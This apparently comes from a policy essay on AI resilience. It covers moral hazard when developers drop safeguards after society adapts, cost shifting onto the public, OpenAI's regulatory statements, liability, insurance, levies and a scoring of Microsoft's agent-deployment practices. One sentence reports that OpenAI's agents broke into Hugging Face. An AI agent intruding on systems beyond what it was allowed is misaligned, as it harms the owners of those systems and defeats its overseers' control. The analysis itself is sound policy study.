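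People may choose differently when adaptation and emission cuts compete for the same money. Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024), in *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, gave 2,182 people in Germany 10 euros each to divide between the two. Before deciding, some participants read about near-term risks to Germany and others about long-term risks to the whole world. A stronger sense of near-term national danger led participants, mainly older ones, to give more to adaptation. A stronger sense of long-term global danger led participants, mainly younger ones, to give more to emission cuts.

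Heckenhahn and colleagues conclude that campaigners who stress local damage may push people towards adaptation and away from emission cuts. Participants moved a fixed sum towards the danger that seemed most pressing. This isn't quite moral hazard, because nobody took less care after gaining protection. Adaptation does not appear to dominate actual budgets. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that it receives 27 per cent of climate finance.

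None of these experiments can show how an AI developer will behave. They lasted a few minutes and tested members of the public, who had little to gain financially from their answers. A developer may save millions by dropping a safeguard, so insured drivers are a closer comparison. That comparison still isn't very close, since drivers risk their own lives as well as other people's.

The climate experiments are more useful for predicting whether voters will keep supporting rules for developers once they hear about society's defences, and on that question the results are mildly reassuring. However, the German result suggests that news about current fraud could shift public money towards stopping fraud and away from research on controlling future systems, even if people remain worried about both.

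### Who pays for the defences

The table takes the earlier example, in which adaptation fails one year in five, and adds a cost of 20 for public defences. For simplicity, the developer pays no compensation.

| | Developer's cost | Cost of public defences | Expected harm to the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Safeguard only | 10 | 0 | 75 | 85 |
| Adaptation only | 0 | 20 | 44 | 64 |
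| Both | 10 | 20 | 33 | 63 |

If the developer drops the safeguard after society adapts, it saves 10 and the public loses 11. If adaptation never failed, the public would lose only 7.5 and the total cost would fall by 2.5, so dropping the safeguard would be efficient. But the developer would still gain at the public's expense. It could leave both sides better off by giving the public 8 of the 10 it saved, but nothing in the example requires this.

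Some adaptations to AI also protect the public from other threats, however. It would be unfair to charge AI developers the whole price of an air filter that also stops influenza. The complaint that the public pays on developers' behalf is stronger for defences that nobody would need without AI, such as tools to detect cloned voices. Even then, people who use AI share in its benefits, and developers would probably pass part of any extra cost on to them.

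### When citizens are told to adapt

Resilience measures can also burden people in ways that aren't financial. Media literacy programmes, which Bengio and colleagues list among these measures, ask ordinary people to be more suspicious and to check more of what they hear. Suppose a woman sends her savings to a criminal who has cloned her grandson's voice. If the government responds mainly by teaching people to recognise fakes, her loss starts to look like her own mistake, even though experts might not have recognised the fake either. Her bank could have called her to confirm the transfer, and the developer of the voice-cloning tool could have required the speaker's consent.

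Critics raised a similar worry about resilience policy long before the idea was applied to AI. Simons and colleagues cite the political theorist David Chandler, whose 2014 book *Resilience* describes a style of government in which failure is the main way to learn about a complex system and the aim is to fail better. If everyone expects failures, it becomes harder to hold anybody responsible for a particular one. Simons and colleagues also describe a possible objection that companies' use of the word "resilience" makes new technology seem inevitable and leaves the people affected to "adjust".

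Advocates of resilience still use the word. Researchers who study communities use it to include changing institutions so that people have better access to resources, which is nearly the opposite of leaving them to cope alone. A useful test of a resilience measure is whether it requires action from the people best able to prevent the harm. Call-backs by banks meet this test because banks have the staff and the telephone numbers, whereas a leaflet telling pensioners to listen carefully fails it because it leaves the work to them.

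### Whether companies have used resilience to resist rules

A clear case of political cover would be a statement that opposes a particular safeguard or rule and gives society's defences as the reason. Simons and colleagues cite *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, an OpenAI paper of April 2026, to support the charge that companies use resilience to oppose regulation, but they don't quote it or name a rule that it opposes.

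OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) comes closer to what the objection describes, because it cites society's ability to adapt as a reason for few new rules. Under one of the two views it describes, AI is a normal technology, society will have a chance to adapt, and conventional public policy should work. OpenAI applies this view to roughly today's level of AI and concludes that most developers, and almost all uses, should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens". It particularly opposes separate rules in each of the 50 US states.

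On the other view, superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt in the normal way. OpenAI says that nobody should deploy such systems unless they can reliably align and control them, and that research might show that the whole field should slow down. But it says that typical regulation probably couldn't do much at that speed, and that the company would rely on working closely with the executive branches of several governments. Ordinary regulation also plays a small part on the first view, where society has time to adapt.

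Even so, the document is not a clear case of using resilience to excuse unsafe models. It names no safeguard that OpenAI wants to drop, and it calls for resilience on both views rather than as a substitute for control. It compares resilience to cybersecurity, which grew up around the internet and reduced the risk "to a level society could live with". That comparison also illustrates cost shifting, since businesses and households pay for much of their protection against flaws in other people's software. A light rule for today's technology also needs to be tied to a date, because the technology changes quickly. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face eight months after the document appeared.

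OpenAI's later statements count against the charge that resilience excuses unsafe models. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a government-wide resilience plan alongside a national safety framework and a stronger federal testing body. In the full blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the company says the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". Its public policy agenda would require the testing body to evaluate the most capable models.

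In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. It also announced support for four Californian bills, on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, protection for young people and safeguards against biological threats. A company that wanted resilience in place of regulation would be unlikely to ask for these measures. But general support for regulation commits a company to little, and a national law could turn out weaker than the state laws it replaced. OpenAI's position on specific duties, such as when it must delay a release, will be better evidence of what it wants.

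In a statement published by MLex, a regulatory news service, OpenAI said that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI, taking account of society's resilience among other things. A government would then have a reason to slow AI down if it found its defences weak, and a reason not to if it found them strong.

Kapoor and Narayanan give critics of regulation a more careful version of the argument. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that restricting AI is a more extraordinary step when a less restrictive alternative exists, such as investment in resilience. The strength of this argument depends largely on whether the alternative exists yet. A working system for screening DNA orders is a reason to restrict models less, but a proposal for one is not. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves doubt that the American federal government will build the defences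 they want, and a company that quoted their argument without mentioning that doubt would be using it as an excuse.

Developers' safety policies don't provide a clear case either. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows weaker safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous model, but it doesn't cite society's defences as a reason. The framework that Z.ai helped write does count resilience in favour of publishing a model's weights. Yet Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks to give defenders time, so it treated weak defences as a reason to wait.

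None of these documents shows a developer removing a safeguard, or a government relaxing a rule, because society had become resilient enough. The objection could still prove right later, since companies don't always publish their reasons and few have had defences strong enough to cite. For now it is mostly a warning, and OpenAI's 2025 document is the best evidence for it.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI

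The OpenAI Foundation, which plans to spend heavily on resilience, controls OpenAI and owns part of it. If most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, a rule that cut the company's value by 10 per cent would cut the Foundation's wealth by more than 5 per cent. The Foundation would then have less to spend on resilience measures such as air filters and hospital computers, so its staff could sincerely believe that strict rules for OpenAI would harm resilience.

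The most likely effect is on what the Foundation chooses to support. Research on better spam filters does OpenAI no harm, while research that found its models unsafe could delay a product. A researcher who hopes for another grant may notice this without being told. Zaremba's plans do include work that could embarrass OpenAI, such as independent evaluation of models. The test will be whether recipients can publish unwelcome findings and still get funding.

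The grants also partly address the complaint about cost shifting, because money from a developer's success is paying for public defences. But the grants are voluntary. The Foundation decides how much to give and to whom, and neither decision depends on how much harm OpenAI's models do. A fund with outside trustees and a fixed income would still pay for these defences while removing most of the conflict of interest.

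### What supporters of adaptation reply

Bernardi and colleagues answer the moral hazard objection directly. They say successful adaptation shouldn't leave developers free to make risky deployment decisions, because adaptation, like a safeguard, can't guarantee zero harm. The one year in five in the numerical example illustrates this.

The reply has a limit, because in the same paper Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation partly as a way to make restrictions less necessary. They hope that an adapted society could enjoy more of the benefits of open models and of knowledge about viruses without unacceptable risk. This benefit would disappear if adaptation never changed what developers may release. The useful distinction is between relaxing a safeguard after somebody has shown that a defence works and relaxing it because somebody has promised to build one. In their warning, they don't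 specify who should check that a defence works, or what a developer must prove.

They also don't say how much developers should contribute to the cost of adaptation. They ask governments, philanthropists and private organisations to fund it, and mention a resilience fund that Microsoft and OpenAI launched in 2024.

Narayanan and Kapoor think developers are morally obliged to bear some of the costs of harmful uses of AI, since they profit from the beneficial ones, but in 2024 they thought no legal tool could enforce this. They say people like to think of safety as a property of models because it would make responsibility simple. A company would be liable only if its model failed to meet a safety guarantee. Once safety also depends on banks, email providers and schools, it is much less clear who should pay when something goes wrong.

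They would start by requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse, though they accept that monitoring won't be enough. They cite the legal principle of the least-cost avoider, which places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. That is probably the host when a criminal makes hundreds of suspicious requests from one account, and the email provider when a convincing email contains nothing suspicious.

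### Liability and insurance

If the developer in the example had to pay for all the harm its model causes, it would keep the safeguard, because spending 10 would save it an expected 11. It would also have a reason to help pay for adaptation, since defences costing 20 would cut its expected bill from 100 to 44. Liability could therefore address both moral hazard and cost shifting without requiring a regulator to choose the safeguards.

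But compensation can make victims and those who protect them careless. In the telephone fraud example, the banks' call-backs saved a country $950,000. If developers had to refund every loss, the banks would have no financial reason to make the calls. Splitting the loss between developers and banks would keep both careful, and a court could reduce the compensation of a bank that had ignored a cheap and well-known precaution.

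Proving which model caused a harm is a harder problem. A victim of voice-cloning fraud rarely knows which model cloned the voice, or whether any model did. Someone may have modified an open-weight model several times since its release. A developer with $1 billion also can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so once the damage is enough to bankrupt it, any further harm costs it nothing.

Compulsory insurance would cover damages that a bankrupt developer could not pay, at least up to the amount insured, and insurers could require safeguards before selling a policy. But insurance could also bring back moral hazard, because an insured developer might run shallower tests or prefer controls that look good to the insurer over ones that reduce the danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* acknowledges that insurers sometimes fail to prevent such behaviour and have helped customers avoid liability.

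Insurance may still be possible despite the lack of past AI disasters. The same paper notes that insurers already use physical models of hurricanes, models of terrorist attacks and maps of how a cyberattack could spread, none of which relies only on past claims. Similar models for AI could at least let insurers distinguish careful developers from careless ones, even if the premium for a catastrophe remained largely a guess.

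### A levy on developers

Governments could avoid having to trace each harm by charging developers a levy in advance and spending the money on public defences. If the developer in the example paid a flat levy of 20, the money would cover the cost of adaptation, but the developer would still drop the safeguard because the levy would be the same with or without it. A levy equal to expected harm would be 44 without the safeguard and 33 with it. Spending 10 on the safeguard would then save the developer 11, so the developer would keep it.

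A levy based on harm requires an estimate of the harm, and developers would dispute every estimate. A cruder version could have two or three rates based on the results of outside tests. The levy would also be difficult to apply to a company that gives its weights away and earns little from them, or to one in a country without the levy. And if a government could spend the proceeds on anything, it might never fund the public defences, although developers would claim to have paid for them.

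### Scoring companies' contributions

Gandhi and colleagues had treated a country's resilience as a condition for a developer to take into account. Simons and colleagues instead propose a way to find out how companies that deploy AI agents strengthen or weaken society's resilience. A company that cites this resilience would then have to show what it had contributed to it.

The framework has 16 indicators. Four concern vulnerability, such as how widely a company deploys its agents and how much it lets them do without approval. Four concern coping, such as stopping an agent or compensating people it has harmed. The other eight concern adaptation, including public reports of incidents and tools that help others defend themselves. Most of the indicators come from a list of priorities that experts at the University of California, Berkeley drew up for managing the risks of AI agents.

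Researchers searched 21 Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages. Coverage was strongest where resilience helps to sell products, such as security software and checks on an agent's identity. It was weaker where a commitment would cost money or limit sales, as with emergency shutdown, compensation and fixed limits on what Microsoft will release. "Remediation" usually meant repairing computers rather than compensating people. For the most dangerous category of models, which includes those able to fully automate AI research, Microsoft's policy was further review rather than a ban on deployment.

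The trial supports the complaint about cost shifting more than the one about political cover. Simons and colleagues found that Microsoft, through its guidance on recommended use, passes responsibility for safe deployment to its customers while promoting "digital workers" that act with less and less supervision. Some of this shift is reasonable, because a hospital knows its patients better than Microsoft does. But customers can't fix a fault in the model, and few can test one thoroughly.

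The method isn't ready to be used for enforcement. It measures what a company publishes, so a careful company that publishes little could do worse than a careless one that publishes a lot. Simons and colleagues warn that a missing passage doesn't prove that a practice is missing. They also haven't tested whether different people would classify the passages the same way. This matters because they write in their discussion that Microsoft's documents don't cover rapid intervention, but their table of evidence lists a check that stops an agent's risky actions while it is running.

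They suggest that future versions could score each company on the share of recommended actions it covers, and that governments could eventually make the most important actions compulsory. If a company's score affected what it had to pay, it would have a strong reason to write documents containing the right words. An assessor would therefore need to see the practices themselves, for instance by asking the company to shut down one of its agents during a drill, or checking whether anyone it had harmed had received any money.
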